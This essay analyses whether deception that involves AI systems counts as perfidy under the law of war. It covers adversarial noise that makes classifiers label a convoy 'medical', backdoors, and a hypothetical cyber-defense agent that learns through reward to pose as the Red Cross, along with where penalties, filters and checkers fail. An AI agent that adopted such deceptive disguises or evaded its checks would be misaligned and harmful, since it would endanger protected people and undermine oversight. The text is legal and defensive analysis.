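A deception can also become perfidy if the deceiver falsely announces his own side's surrender. Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett describe such a case in *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2020). Soldiers defending a city receive a fake video in which their own chief of defense says the attackers have surrendered and orders them to stand down. The attackers enter the city unopposed and open fire. This is perfidy because the defenders held their fire out of respect for a surrender.

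If the fake general announces that the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire, and the deceiver then attacks, most of the sources suggest that this is illegal, but for different reasons. *Treachery and Perfidy*, an Army training text based on the 1956 manual, treats a false broadcast of an armistice as treacherous. The 2019 manual's ban on feigning non-hostile relations would also cover it, with or without casualties. Article 37 is less explicit, since its examples include false surrenders and false negotiations under a white flag but not false ceasefires. The stronger view is probably that a ceasefire creates a legal duty not to attack, and that the deceiver exploits the enemy's respect for that duty, though one could argue that a ceasefire only suspends the fighting and gives soldiers no protected status.

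A forged order to "hold your fire until dawn" might have the same effect on the battlefield as a false ceasefire announcement. The order is probably a lawful ruse if it gives no reason or a military one, such as saving ammunition, but it probably becomes a violation if it adds that the enemy has agreed to a truce. If the deceiver forges the order as a video and posts it publicly, it may also mislead civilians, reporters or his own public, which raises separate legal questions.

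### A drone marked as an ambulance

An army misuses the red cross as soon as it paints the emblem on an ammunition drone. If soldiers let the drone pass because of the emblem and it explodes and kills them, the army has also committed perfidy. If the drone destroys only an unmanned radar, Article 37's ban on perfidy does not apply, but the misuse of the emblem is still unlawful. When software rather than a soldier lets the drone through, lawyers disagree about whether the army betrayed anyone's confidence.

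A weapon that merely looks civilian, such as an armed drone built to resemble a delivery drone, is harder to classify. Lawyers disagreed about a similar case, the killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008 by a bomb hidden in what appeared to be a civilian vehicle. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2015 exchange in which Rogier Bartels argued that killing with military equipment disguised as civilian objects is perfidy, and Kevin Jon Heller disagreed. The case for perfidy is that the disguise makes the enemy think he must not attack the object. A counterargument is that the victim may never consider attacking it and simply fails to notice a weapon, as in any ambush.

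In a war between states, customary law also requires a military aircraft, including a drone, to carry external marks of its nationality and military character before it may attack. Land vehicles need no such marks, so an army may leave a ground robot unmarked, but it may not mark the robot falsely.

### A warship posing as a merchant ship

Naval custom is more permissive. A warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral one, to approach or escape an enemy, but must lower it and raise its own before opening fire. Article 39 expressly preserves the customary rules on flags at sea. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1995 restatement of naval law by legal experts, lists the kinds of vessel that a warship may never actively simulate. The list includes hospital ships, vessels on humanitarian missions, and passenger ships carrying civilians, but not ordinary cargo ships.

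By analogy with the rule on false flags, a warship could probably broadcast a cargo ship's identity by radio while it approaches, but it would have to stop broadcasting it before firing. A strict reader could object that the exception for flags does not cover radio identities. If the warship launched missiles while still broadcasting the false identity and killed enemy sailors, there would be a strong case for perfidy, since Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example. A false distress call would be unlawful even before the warship fired, because it misuses a protected signal.

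The disagreement extends to ships' lights. Lee (2022) reports that the US Navy's legal handbook lists deceptive lighting as a ruse, while one commentator calls its use in an attack perfidy because the lights suggest that the ship has protected status. The Navy's position is easier to defend when the lights merely disguise a warship's identity than when they make it look like a vessel the enemy may not attack.

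It can also be hard to establish afterwards what a ship pretended to be. In 1941 the German raider *Kormoran*, disguised as a merchant ship, sank the Australian cruiser *Sydney*, which had come surprisingly close. For decades people suspected that the Germans had faked a surrender or an emergency, or had fired without revealing who they were. In 2009 an Australian inquiry found no evidence for any of these theories.

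## Is it perfidy if the deceiver or the deceived is a machine?

Lawyers disagree about whether an army commits perfidy if it fools only a machine. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I refers to an adversary's "confidence" and to what the deceiver leads him "to believe", and a program that sorts vehicles into categories has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Perfidy also requires an intent to betray, and courts look for intent in people, so a trick that an AI system found by itself may not be perfidy even if it kills. The ban on misusing protected signs covers many cases that the perfidy rule may not cover.

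### The medical convoy

Law-of-war scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei set out the problem with a scenario in their June 2026 article on "AI-on-AI perfidy" for West Point's Lieber Institute. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles broadcast humanitarian transponder codes (radio signals that identify the sender), move as a medical evacuation would, and have digital signatures that match entries in a registry of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy "medical" and recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label. The vehicles are all unmanned carriers, and minutes later they release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which cause casualties among the defenders.

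This case clearly meets most of the conditions for perfidy. The signals indicated medical transports, which have specific protection from attack. The planners meant to exploit that protection, and soldiers were killed or wounded as a result. The dispute is over whether the signals invited anyone's confidence.

In the scenario, no officer looks at the label. If an officer had seen "medical" on a screen and decided not to fire, a person would have believed the false claim, and the operation would be perfidious on any reading. This would be true even if the officer were far from the highway, because under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* the person deceived and the person killed may be different people.

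### The strict reading

On the strict reading, there is no perfidy unless a human being was fooled. Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, makes the fullest case for it. His argument has four steps:

1. Perfidy requires inviting an adversary's confidence in a legal protection.
2. An adversary is a person or a group of people. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and nobody can kill or injure an object.
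3. Confidence means trust. A computer doesn't trust anything, because it only carries out its programming.
4. Therefore, deceiving a computer without deceiving a person is not perfidy.

The rules that courts would apply support the second step. As Price points out, both the International Criminal Court's definition of treacherous killing and the American rules for military commissions refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

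Velenczei defended the third step in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* in 2025, before she wrote with White and Kwik. She argued that "belief" in Article 37 is a subjective mental state involving trust, and that AI systems cannot form one, although they come close to some parts of believing when they learn from repeated events. An enemy can deceive a person who operates a machine remotely, but she thought that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense was "highly limited, if not impossible". She takes an example from the legal scholar William Boothby, in which a weapon is programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag. An enemy who abuses the flag to attack is plainly inviting confidence, but it is unclear whether the weapon can have confidence in anything.

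Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, also preferred the strict reading, arguing that machines "cannot be fooled into anything". He called this view preliminary and mentioned the alternative, that a weapon is an extension of its user's will, so whoever fools the weapon fools the user. Two of the 2026 article's three authors had thus previously leaned toward the opposite view.

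#### Two pacemakers

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts disagreed over whether it is perfidy for malware to attack an enemy commander's pacemaker by posing as a legitimate update. A majority thought it was, but a minority argued that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

Price sides with the minority but takes the main objection seriously. Suppose one official's pacemaker installs updates automatically, while another official must approve each update on his phone. The same malware, disguised as an update, kills both men. On the strict reading, only the second killing is perfidious, because only the second man believed the update was real. The attacker could even avoid committing perfidy by having the malware switch the second pacemaker to automatic updates, so that neither man is deceived.

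Price replies that the wrong in perfidy is the abuse of trust, since killing an enemy commander is otherwise lawful. If no person was deceived, the death gives people no new reason to doubt each other's messages. He compares computers to passwords, which each side has to guard for itself. He also objects on practical grounds that nearly all of cyberspace is civilian, so malware has to resemble civilian code to hide. A rule that treated this as feigning civilian status would outlaw most cyber operations, and Price expects states would ignore it.

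### The functional reading

White and colleagues define reliance by what a system does. If a signal leads an AI system to hold fire as the law would require, the system has relied on the signal, whether or not it believed anything. Their definition resembles Francis Rhys Ward's functional definition of deception, which is also based only on behavior.

Their definition of AI-to-AI perfidy has four parts. The deceiver simulates a cue that indicates legal protection. The deceiver designs the deception to work on the enemy's recognition system, whether or not it also fools people. The system responds by complying with the law, for example by holding fire or rerouting forces. The deceiver then exploits that compliance to harm people.

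The main argument for this reading is that the ban exists to keep signals of protection reliable enough for armies to act on. White and colleagues think that a machine standing in for a human decision maker should count as an extension of that person. Price himself gives this some support when he notes that the commander remains responsible for deciding who is protected, even when software does the sorting. If the law treats the software's decision as the commander's when the software wrongly attacks an ambulance, it seems reasonable to do the same when a fake ambulance fools the software.

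Price's argument is also stronger for the pacemaker than for the convoy. The pacemaker accepts the update because it passes a technical check that has nothing to do with the law of war. Price rightly observes that nothing about the pacemaker case would change if engineers made the software record "Update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status" in its log. The surveillance system in the convoy case, by contrast, has a category for medical vehicles, and its designers linked that category to holding fire because the law protects such vehicles. One can therefore reject the majority's view of the pacemaker and still consider the convoy perfidious.

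His claim that trust survives also fits the convoy case less well. After the ambush, the defenders would probably tell their systems to ignore or override medical codes, which would endanger the next real ambulance. The ban exists to prevent that damage, which would follow even though the trick had deceived no human.

The functional reading is much harder to apply in a criminal court. The phrase "one or more persons" is hard to read as including a classifier, and the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. The best answer may be that a state that sends such a convoy violates Article 37, but the International Criminal Court could not convict its officers of treacherous killing. No court appears to have decided this question.

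The dispute might not determine whether this operation was lawful. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the painted emblem and of the signals that the treaties reserve for medical transport, some of which are electronic. If the convoy's codes are among those signals, the senders broke the law whether a person or a machine received the broadcast.

### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues' strongest argument is that if the law allowed enemies to fake protected status, armies would have a reason to make their systems less careful. The more faithfully a system recognizes and spares protected people and vehicles, the more an enemy can exploit it by faking that status, which they call the "compliance paradox".

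Suppose a classifier holds fire for 99% of the vehicles that broadcast medical codes and attacks the rest. An enemy who sends ten false ambulances would probably get nearly all of them through. The army could retrain the classifier to hold fire only 60% of the time, which would stop about four of the ten. But the classifier would then also attack 40 of every 100 real ambulances instead of one, so the enemy's deception would lead to more attacks on the wounded.

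Human soldiers face the same choice after a false surrender, but scale and predictability make it worse with machines. A false signal that fools one copy of a classifier will probably fool every copy in the fleet. Boothby has suggested that AI may be harder to trick than people in some respects, since it feels no pity for a wounded man. White and colleagues reply that an enemy can exploit a machine without appealing to pity. If a system always applies the same rule, the enemy can probe it until he knows exactly what makes it hold fire.

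Price accepts that if enemies could freely exploit systems that are good at telling soldiers from civilians, armies might avoid those systems or lower their standards. He proposes widening the rules on protected emblems and leaving perfidy as a wrong done to people. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), suggest that part of this proposal is unnecessary. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war.) In their view, the existing ban on misusing emblems is absolute, so it applies whether the misuse deceives a human or a machine.

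The strict reading therefore leaves its largest gap where protection does not depend on an emblem. A soldier might dress as a farmer to get past an autonomous sentry gun, then shoot the men sleeping behind it. This would be perfidy if a human sentry had let him pass, but on the strict reading it is not perfidy if only the gun's software took him for a civilian. He has not misused a protected sign either. An army that used such guns would have good reason to program them to shoot anyone dressed as a farmer, including real farmers.

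A ban does not solve the technical problem, because an enemy willing to break the law can still exploit a careful system. White and colleagues accept that armies also need systems that are harder to fool.

### Noise that a classifier reads as "medical"

Classifiers learn statistical patterns from their training examples, and some of those patterns are not features a person would use, so a classifier can be fooled by an object that people recognize easily. In a 2017 experiment that Kwik describes, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle with a specially designed surface. People saw a turtle, but Google's image classifier labeled it a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when the researchers rotated it.

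An enemy could use the same weakness to obtain protection. Instead of broadcasting a humanitarian code, the convoy might send a signal that sounds like random noise but that the defenders' system labels "medical". White and colleagues regard this as equivalent to showing a false emblem, provided that someone designed the noise to get that label. Under the strict reading, it would not be perfidy, because no person could perceive the claim to protection.

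The ban on misusing emblems does not clearly apply either, because the noise isn't an emblem or a recognized signal. Price considers the similar case of "adversarial stickers" on a soldier's clothes that a weapon classifies as a red cross but people cannot see. He would extend the emblem rule to images that someone intends a machine to classify as an emblem. That would cover the stickers, but it would not obviously cover noise that produces the label "medical" without resembling a red cross. To cover such noise, the rule would have to refer to the label as well.

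The legal scholar Blaise Cathcart has argued that an army commits perfidy if it alters the enemy's targeting database to show its own headquarters as a hospital. Henderson and colleagues agree only if the headquarters is directly involved in planning and carrying out operations that kill, injure or capture the enemy. If it handles only supplies, they doubt that the change is unlawful at all, unless the database marks hospitals with a picture of the emblem. The legality of the same deception could then depend on whether the enemy's software displays an icon or a word, which would be strange.

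A rule based on labels would also have to allow camouflage, since an army may lawfully coat a tank so that enemy software classifies it as a rock. Kwik distinguishes patterns that make a classifier output a protected label, such as "civilian", from those that only stop it from reporting a target. Intent to abuse the law is easier to establish for the first kind.

This distinction works if the deceiver knows which label he is producing, but he may not. An engineer with a stolen copy of the enemy's weapon software could adjust a pattern on a tank until the weapon stops firing at it, without ever checking the label. If the software now classifies the tank as an ambulance, the effect is the same as if he had aimed for that label, although he intended only to hide the tank. Whether he had a duty to check is a question about intent and foresight, and it becomes more pressing when an AI system makes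 the adjustments.

### Finding the intent behind a machine's trick

The Case Matrix Network lists the intent to betray as a specific mental element of treacherous killing, separate from the act of inviting confidence. A learning system can have intent under Ward's definition, but a court cannot try or imprison it, so the legal inquiry must concern its designers, operators and commanders.

In 2015, when drones were the main concern, Henderson and colleagues proposed asking whether anyone had deliberately invited confidence in a protected status. One of their examples is an underwater drone shaped like a fish. An enemy sailor may leave it alone because it seems harmless, but the law of war gives fish no special protection. The drone's makers only exploit his failure to notice a weapon, which is closer to camouflage than to perfidy. But Henderson and colleagues think a broadly human-shaped ground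 robot should carry a uniform or similar mark, because an unmarked one would put real civilians at risk.

They also consider whether the operators could be the deceivers. They think military crews who fly armed drones should wear uniforms, however far they are from the battlefield, because the markings on the aircraft do not distinguish the crew from civilians. They acknowledge the counterargument that an enemy who never sees the crew cannot place confidence in their clothes.

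The test of deliberateness works well when a person chose the disguise, but it gives no clear answer when a person chose only the goal and a learning system chose the disguise. Henderson and colleagues also leave open whether intent should be judged subjectively, by what the deceiver had in mind, or objectively. This matters a lot with a learning system, because its behavior may show a suspicious pattern that nobody had in mind.

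#### The designer who builds the trick in

A designer who programs the convoy to broadcast medical codes so that the enemy will hold fire has the required intent, even though software decides when to send them. White and colleagues limit their definition to this kind of deliberate bad faith by designers or operators because it is closest to how lawyers have always understood perfidy.

Less direct methods can amount to the same thing. Suppose the designer trains an agent with a reward for getting past enemy sensors, and gives it a short menu of signals that includes a hospital's identity code. The code has no honest use on an attack mission, so including it suggests that the designer wanted the agent to learn to use it. That inference would be much weaker if the designer gave the agent a radio that could transmit any signal.

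An operator who launches the convoy without knowing about the trick does not share the designer's intent, so he would not have committed perfidy himself.

#### The commander who knows it might happen

Suppose nobody wanted the agent to broadcast a hospital's code, but it did so in three of 200 simulated test missions. The commander reads the test report and uses the agent anyway. He intends the betrayal if he uses the agent because he hopes it will do this again, but if he regrets the risk and accepts it, he is reckless, which is not normally the same as intent.

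The Rome Statute's general rule is that a person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A 1.5% chance (three in 200) that the agent broadcasts the code on a single mission falls well short of that. But if the commander sends the agent on 200 missions, the chance that it broadcasts the code at least once is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%. He would be nearly certain that a violation would occur at some point, though he would not expect one on any particular mission. A court probably would not combine the risks in this way, especially since treacherous killing requires an intent to betray the particular people who relied on the signal.

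His position gets worse once the agent has posed as a hospital and soldiers have died. If he keeps using it unchanged after a report of this, he can hardly call the next incident an unwelcome surprise.

#### The designer who could not have foreseen it

If careful tests didn't reveal a machine's deception and no reasonable expert would have expected it, nobody intended to betray anyone, and there is no perfidy. Kwik and Wiese give the example of a defensive agent that learns to pose as the Red Cross without any human intending or foreseeing it. They conclude that the lack of foresight doesn't matter under the ban on misusing protected emblems, because that ban requires no intent.

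The individual's position differs from the state's, however. To prove the crime of misusing the Geneva emblems, a prosecutor must show that the accused used an emblem, knew or should have known that such use was prohibited, and knew that it could lead to death or serious injury. A designer who had no idea that the system would use the emblem would not meet these conditions, so the army would have broken the law of war without anyone having committed a war crime.

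### Who answers when no human intended it?

#### The state

State responsibility is the simplest route because it doesn't require convicting anyone. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Deploying an AI agent is such an act, so a state cannot escape responsibility by claiming that the software acted alone.

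The state must still have violated a rule, and only some rules require intent. If its AI agent broadcasts a protected medical signal, the state has violated the ban on misusing such signals, whatever its officers expected. If the agent disguises an armed robot as an ordinary civilian vehicle and the robot kills someone, the relevant rule is the ban on perfidy, which requires intent, and the state can deny that any official intended a betrayal. Unless another rule applies, the victims may have no claim if no official foresaw the disguise, although they would have one if the agent had unexpectedly used a red cross instead.

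#### The commander

Command responsibility is a possible solution. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, about them and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so a commander who never opened the test report could still be responsible.

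But command responsibility makes a commander liable for failing to stop someone else's crime, so it requires a crime. If a sergeant deliberately selects the hospital code and the commander ignores the warning signs, the doctrine applies as usual. If the agent found the code by itself, no subordinate intended to betray anyone, so there was no treacherous killing for the commander to prevent. Treating the agent as a subordinate would not change this unless the court accepted that software can form criminal intent.

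The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) makes clear that using AI is no defense, and it lists Article 28 among the bases for holding people responsible. It counts AI as a cyber means of committing crimes and notes that a computer system can be part of a crime while working exactly as planned, for instance when software assigns and authorizes targets automatically. The final policy followed on December 3, 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, it recognizes a need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility, which suggests the prosecutor does not regard the question as settled.

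#### Should recklessness be enough?

One way to close the gap would be to hold people responsible for perfidy if they knowingly took an unreasonable risk that it would occur. White and colleagues ask what standard of recklessness or foreseeability should apply to systems that can discover perfidious tactics, but leave the answer to others.

Kwik's 2024 article offers a possible model from a related area of law. He considers who should count as the attacker when one side's countermeasure makes the other side's weapon fire at the wrong target. He distinguishes purpose, knowledge and recklessness, and argues that someone who did not want the harm should still bear an attacker's duties if he could reasonably foresee it. Under a similar rule for perfidy, the commander in the example would be responsible once he had read about the three simulated missions.

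The prosecutor's draft policy suggests a less radical approach, in which intent remains necessary but a court can infer it from the choice of weapon. An indiscriminate attack may count as an intentional attack on civilians in some circumstances, and using a weapon with indiscriminate effects is relevant evidence. The draft applies this to destructive software that spreads indiscriminately from computer to computer. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that an officer who repeatedly used an agent known to fake protected status must have wanted the benefit of the deception.

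The case against a recklessness standard is that perfidy is a crime of bad faith. A commander who took a foolish risk with new software did not invite anyone's trust in order to betray it, and calling him treacherous may weaken the word. Almost any adaptive system also carries some risk of unlawful deception, so the standard would need a risk threshold that commanders could apply in advance.

The case for a recklessness standard is probably stronger than the case for requiring intent. If only intent counts, an army best protects itself from a perfidy charge by testing as little as possible, because a commander who never learned that his agent poses as a hospital cannot have intended it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality before using them, which limits such deliberate ignorance. But Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two Dutch military scholars, question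 in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) whether these reviews can cope with systems that may behave differently afterwards. A recklessness standard would give commanders a reason to keep testing.

### What an investigator would need

White and colleagues expect states to claim that a deception was an unforeseen product of machine learning. Checking that claim would require access to the system itself and to the choices that shaped it. The most useful evidence from the deceiver's side would include:

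- The training goal and the list of available actions. These would show whether designers rewarded the system for making the enemy hold fire, and whether they gave it protected signals to use.
- Test results, including failed tests and the names of those who received the reports. These bear on what a commander knew or should have known.
- The exact version of the software used in the attack. A later update might have removed the behavior.
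- A log of what the system transmitted, along with the orders and limits it was operating under.
- Records of any changes after earlier incidents, or of a decision to change nothing.

With a working copy of the agent, an investigator could rerun the mission in a simulation where the enemy no longer spares medical vehicles. If the agent stopped sending medical codes, it had probably been sending them to keep the enemy from attacking. This would show what the agent had learned to do, but not whether anyone had wanted it to learn that.

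The deceived army also has important evidence. Kwik points out that it is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong inside its own system, so it has reason to keep good records. It would need the original sensor data, its classifier's label and confidence score, and the rule that made the weapon hold fire. It should also record whether a person saw the label before the attack, because on the strict reading that fact alone could decide whether the deception was perfidy.

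The technical design may also be evidence of intent. Kwik gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone plants in an enemy's AI during development and triggers later. He thinks a court could conclude that whoever planted it almost certainly wanted the result, because a backdoor gives such close control over what the system does and when. Noise that reliably produces the label "medical", and no other, would support a similar conclusion about its designer. But if an agent stumbled on the noise during training, the noise might look identical, and only the training records would show the difference. The army under investigation would normally hold those records and could classify or delete them.

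## Can the legal prohibitions be built into an AI system?

Engineers can build some of the prohibitions into an AI system, mainly those that concern a known sign. They can stop an agent from displaying a red cross or transmitting a hospital's identity code. Preventing it from resembling a hospital in some way that nobody listed is much harder. Getting it to distinguish a lawful civilian disguise from a perfidious one is harder still, because the difference depends on the disguise's purpose. Many language models can describe the law of war fairly well but still break it in simulated conflicts. No published test appears to measure perfidy specifically.

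### A cyber-defense agent that poses as the Red Cross

Kwik and Wiese's Lieber Institute article of December 2025 explains how a defensive agent could come to pose as the Red Cross without anyone telling it to. Their agent guards a military network, detecting cyberattacks and choosing responses on behalf of its human operators. Armed forces want such agents because they are short of human cyber defenders. The agents also look harmless, since they attack nobody, and Kwik and Wiese know of no earlier legal objection to using AI in purely defensive cybersecurity. The trick would develop in four steps:

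1. Designers give the agent a goal, such as minimizing the number of successful attacks, and let it find its own methods by trial and error.
2. The agent learns from records of past attacks, or from the internet, that attackers tend to leave the ICRC's systems alone.
3. It already has the means to imitate them. Defensive agents commonly set up "honeypots", fake systems that distract attackers, and these can resemble another organization's network.
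4. It makes its own network look like the ICRC's. Attacks fall, and the reward reinforces the behavior.

The operators might notice only that attacks had become less frequent. Kwik and Wiese base their argument on what such agents can do, and they cite no case of one doing this. The trick works only against attackers who respect the ICRC, so an agent would be most likely to learn it against a law-abiding enemy.

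Kwik and Wiese read the ban on misusing protected signs as requiring neither intent nor foresight. On that reading, the agent's army would be breaking the law as soon as the emblem appeared, even if no attacker ever saw it.

### Penalizing the trick or removing it

Designers who foresee that an agent might disguise its machines as belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could penalize this during training. Suppose the agent guards 100 machines and loses one point for every attack. In a typical week, attackers strike 30 times if the machines are unmarked and 5 times if they are disguised as the ICRC's, so the disguise saves the agent 25 points.

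If the designers subtract another 20 points for posing, the agent still learns to pose, because it scores −25 when it poses and −30 when it is honest. With a penalty of 30 points, posing scores −35 and the agent stops. The penalty deters posing only if it is larger than 25 points.

That threshold rises with the number of attacks. If attacks quadruple, the agent faces 120 attacks when unmarked and 20 when posing. With the 30-point penalty, posing then scores −50 and staying unmarked scores −120, so an agent that is still learning would start posing again. The threshold also rises when violations go undetected. If the training software recognizes only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 50 points to outweigh the 25 attacks that posing avoided in the original case. A very large penalty, such as a million points, may make the agent stop using decoys altogether if it is sometimes applied to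 borderline ones.

The alternative to penalizing a prohibited act is to remove it from the agent's options. Separate software deletes the act before the agent chooses, so the agent can't pose as the ICRC, however many attacks that would avoid. Removal works only for acts that engineers can describe, but it prevents violations during training too, whereas an agent that learns from penalties normally has to try an act before it discovers the penalty.

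### What removal misses

If engineers block the ICRC's name, emblem and web addresses, the agent can still copy the software, machine names and daily traffic pattern of a hospital's record system without showing any emblem. If attackers take the network for a hospital and strike only 7 times, this imitation becomes the agent's best option. Renaming a machine and changing its traffic pattern are each ordinary camouflage. Only the combination looks like a hospital, so a filter that examines one act at a time would let it through.

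Engineers would also need lawyers to tell them what belongs on the list. Kwik and Wiese note that lawyers still debate whether an internet domain, a machine's numerical address or its metadata can count as a protected indicator. A cautious army could block all three.

A list also covers only the signs that existed when someone wrote it. An army could avoid this problem by listing the disguises an agent may use, such as an empty server or another of its own units, and blocking everything else. But the army would lose much of the inventiveness that makes a learning agent attractive, and the agent might still make an approved disguise look medical.

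Civilian disguise is the hardest case for either kind of list, because the same act can be lawful or unlawful. Kwik and Wiese think that a purely defensive network may pose as an ordinary civilian one, much as a soldier uses camouflage, since the disguise harms nobody. If the same machines begin guiding drones to their targets, the disguise may help to kill people and could arguably be perfidy. To follow the rule, the agent would have to know what the machines are for, which the staff of a secret strike mission may not want to tell it.

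Posing as an enemy network raises a similar problem, because states disagree about whether enemy emblems may be used outside an attack. A defensive agent would be allowed to pose as an enemy network under the American reading but not under a broader reading of the prohibition, so allies who share a network might need different settings for different parts of it.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard covers all these cases, and they fail in different ways.

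| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden identities | Use of a listed name, sign or address, whatever the reward | Look-alikes, new signs, and disguises whose legality depends on their purpose |
| Supervised training, in which people label examples as allowed or forbidden | Many variants that resemble the examples | Unfamiliar variants; further learning may also weaken the lesson |
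| Separate checker that reviews each act | Some violations that the agent did not recognize | Violations that the checker also misses, and lawful acts that it blocks |
| Referral of doubtful cases to a person | Violations that someone or something flags in time | Violations that look routine; delay for the rest |
| Authenticated digital emblem | Forged emblems | Imitations without an emblem, stolen credentials, and misuse by genuine holders |

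Kwik and Wiese favor supervised training that limits which domains, signs and addresses the agent may imitate, while leaving it free to explore other defenses. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult to combine with reinforcement learning, because the agent can face so many situations and take so many actions that human trainers could label only a small fraction of them.

A separate checker has an advantage because it is not rewarded when the deception succeeds. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recommends one for military language models, which would flag uncertain outputs and require a human decision on them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a stricter "legal interlock" that blocks any engagement outside the mission plan. The commander and the legal officer still make the judgments that determine whether an attack is lawful. An interlock could enforce a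 list of approved disguises, but it would also enforce any mistakes in the list.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well a checker might work. They asked five language models to judge whether 27 military plans complied with the law of war, and compared the answers with those of human experts. Agreement with the experts was 88.9% when models followed a checklist written by military lawyers, and 71.1% without it.

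The errors matter more than the average. The published rates imply that 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 were not. With the checklist, the five models together missed 11 of 70 violations, or about 16%, and wrongly judged 6% of the lawful plans to be unlawful. Without it, they missed 26, or 37%. A good checklist helps a great deal, but a checker that misses one violation in six should at most be a backup to other checks. The sample is small, and the plans were mostly about whom and what to attack, so lawyers would have to write a new checklist for deception.

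False alarms would add to the problem of human review. If an agent proposed 300 events an hour and a checker wrongly stopped 6% of the lawful ones, people would have to examine about 18 an hour. At 30 minutes each, this would occupy nine officers full time.

Referral also depends on recognizing that a case is doubtful, which language models do poorly. When Li and colleagues removed much of the information from a scenario, the models did not reliably ask for clarification or become more cautious, and often fell back on crude comparisons such as troop numbers. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other. A fixed rule, such as referring every identity the agent has not used before, would probably be safer than letting the agent decide when to refer.

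### An emblem that software can check

Anyone can copy a picture of a red cross onto a web page. Since 2020 the ICRC has been working with research institutions on a digital emblem that software could authenticate. *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (Vignati, 2026) describes it as a symbol in cyberspace for protection that the law already grants. Nearly four years of consultations led the ICRC to a design called ADEM, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Linker, Jackson and Basin (2023) drafted a specification for ADEM in *An Authenticated Digital EMblem*.

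The design relies on digital signatures. A hospital signs its emblem with a secret key, and a certificate from a recognized authority confirms that the key belongs to the hospital. Any attacker can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the key. Kwik and Wiese therefore think a cyber-defense agent is extremely unlikely to forge a signature.

The emblem might also reduce the agent's incentive to pose as a hospital. If attackers spared only networks with a valid signature, an imitation without one would still suffer the full 30 attacks. However, the law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem, so attackers cannot lawfully treat a missing signature as permission to attack. Careful attackers would therefore still spare a convincing imitation of an unmarked hospital.

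A valid signature also identifies the key holder but doesn't verify what the machines are doing. An agent with access to a server that has a genuine emblem could move military data there. This would plainly be unlawful, but the signature would remain valid.

Such misuse could be hard to discover. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which considers signals that drones and other machines could recognize, notes that people can photograph a misused red cross but may not be able to see a digital one. A drone might spare a target because of the emblem and never report this to its operators. Even if it did, they might not be able to tell whether the emblem was used legitimately. Armies would then have less reason to trust the emblem.

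The project is moving from research toward use. ADEM was tested at an exercise run by the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, though Kwik and Wiese do not report the results. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on July 9, 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand reports that technical standards come next, and that the emblem is not meant to replace ordinary cybersecurity. The ICRC is still discussing with governments how to incorporate the emblem into the law.

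Seydtaghia, in *ICRC launches a digital emblem*, reports that it is not yet clear whether armed forces and hackers will respect the emblem. The ICRC has reason to worry, because about four years before the launch, hackers broke into servers holding its data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. A system with legal limits built into its software, such as the interlock in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would still need an Article 36 review.

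The cyber-defense agent might not get a legal review. A program that only protects a network is hardly a weapon, although an army that uses it to disguise military systems has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. If officials treated the agent as ordinary security software, perhaps nobody would ask whether it could misuse an emblem.

If a review takes place, the reviewers need evidence of how the agent behaves. To be 95% confident that it misuses a protected sign in fewer than one mission in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 test missions without a violation, because an agent that misuses a sign in one mission in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing that many (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

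The tests also have to let the agent benefit from cheating. If the simulated attackers target the Red Cross as readily as anyone else, the agent gains nothing by posing as the Red Cross and will probably pass. It might then start doing so within weeks of meeting a real enemy who obeys the law. Reviewers therefore need to include law-abiding opponents in the simulation, which they might not think to do when testing a defense against hackers.

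An agent that keeps learning after the review weakens even good evidence, because the 3,000 missions describe a version that no longer exists. States have several ways to respond, each with a cost:

- They can stop the learning before deployment. The agent then behaves as it did in the tests, at least in similar conditions, but it can't adapt when the enemy does.
- They can repeat the review after every significant change. An agent that updates itself nightly would need 365 reviews a year, so officials would have to decide which changes matter, or automate most of the testing.
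- They can let the agent learn only within fixed limits, and review the limits. This works for the acts that engineers can remove, but it leaves look-alike disguises and changes of purpose.

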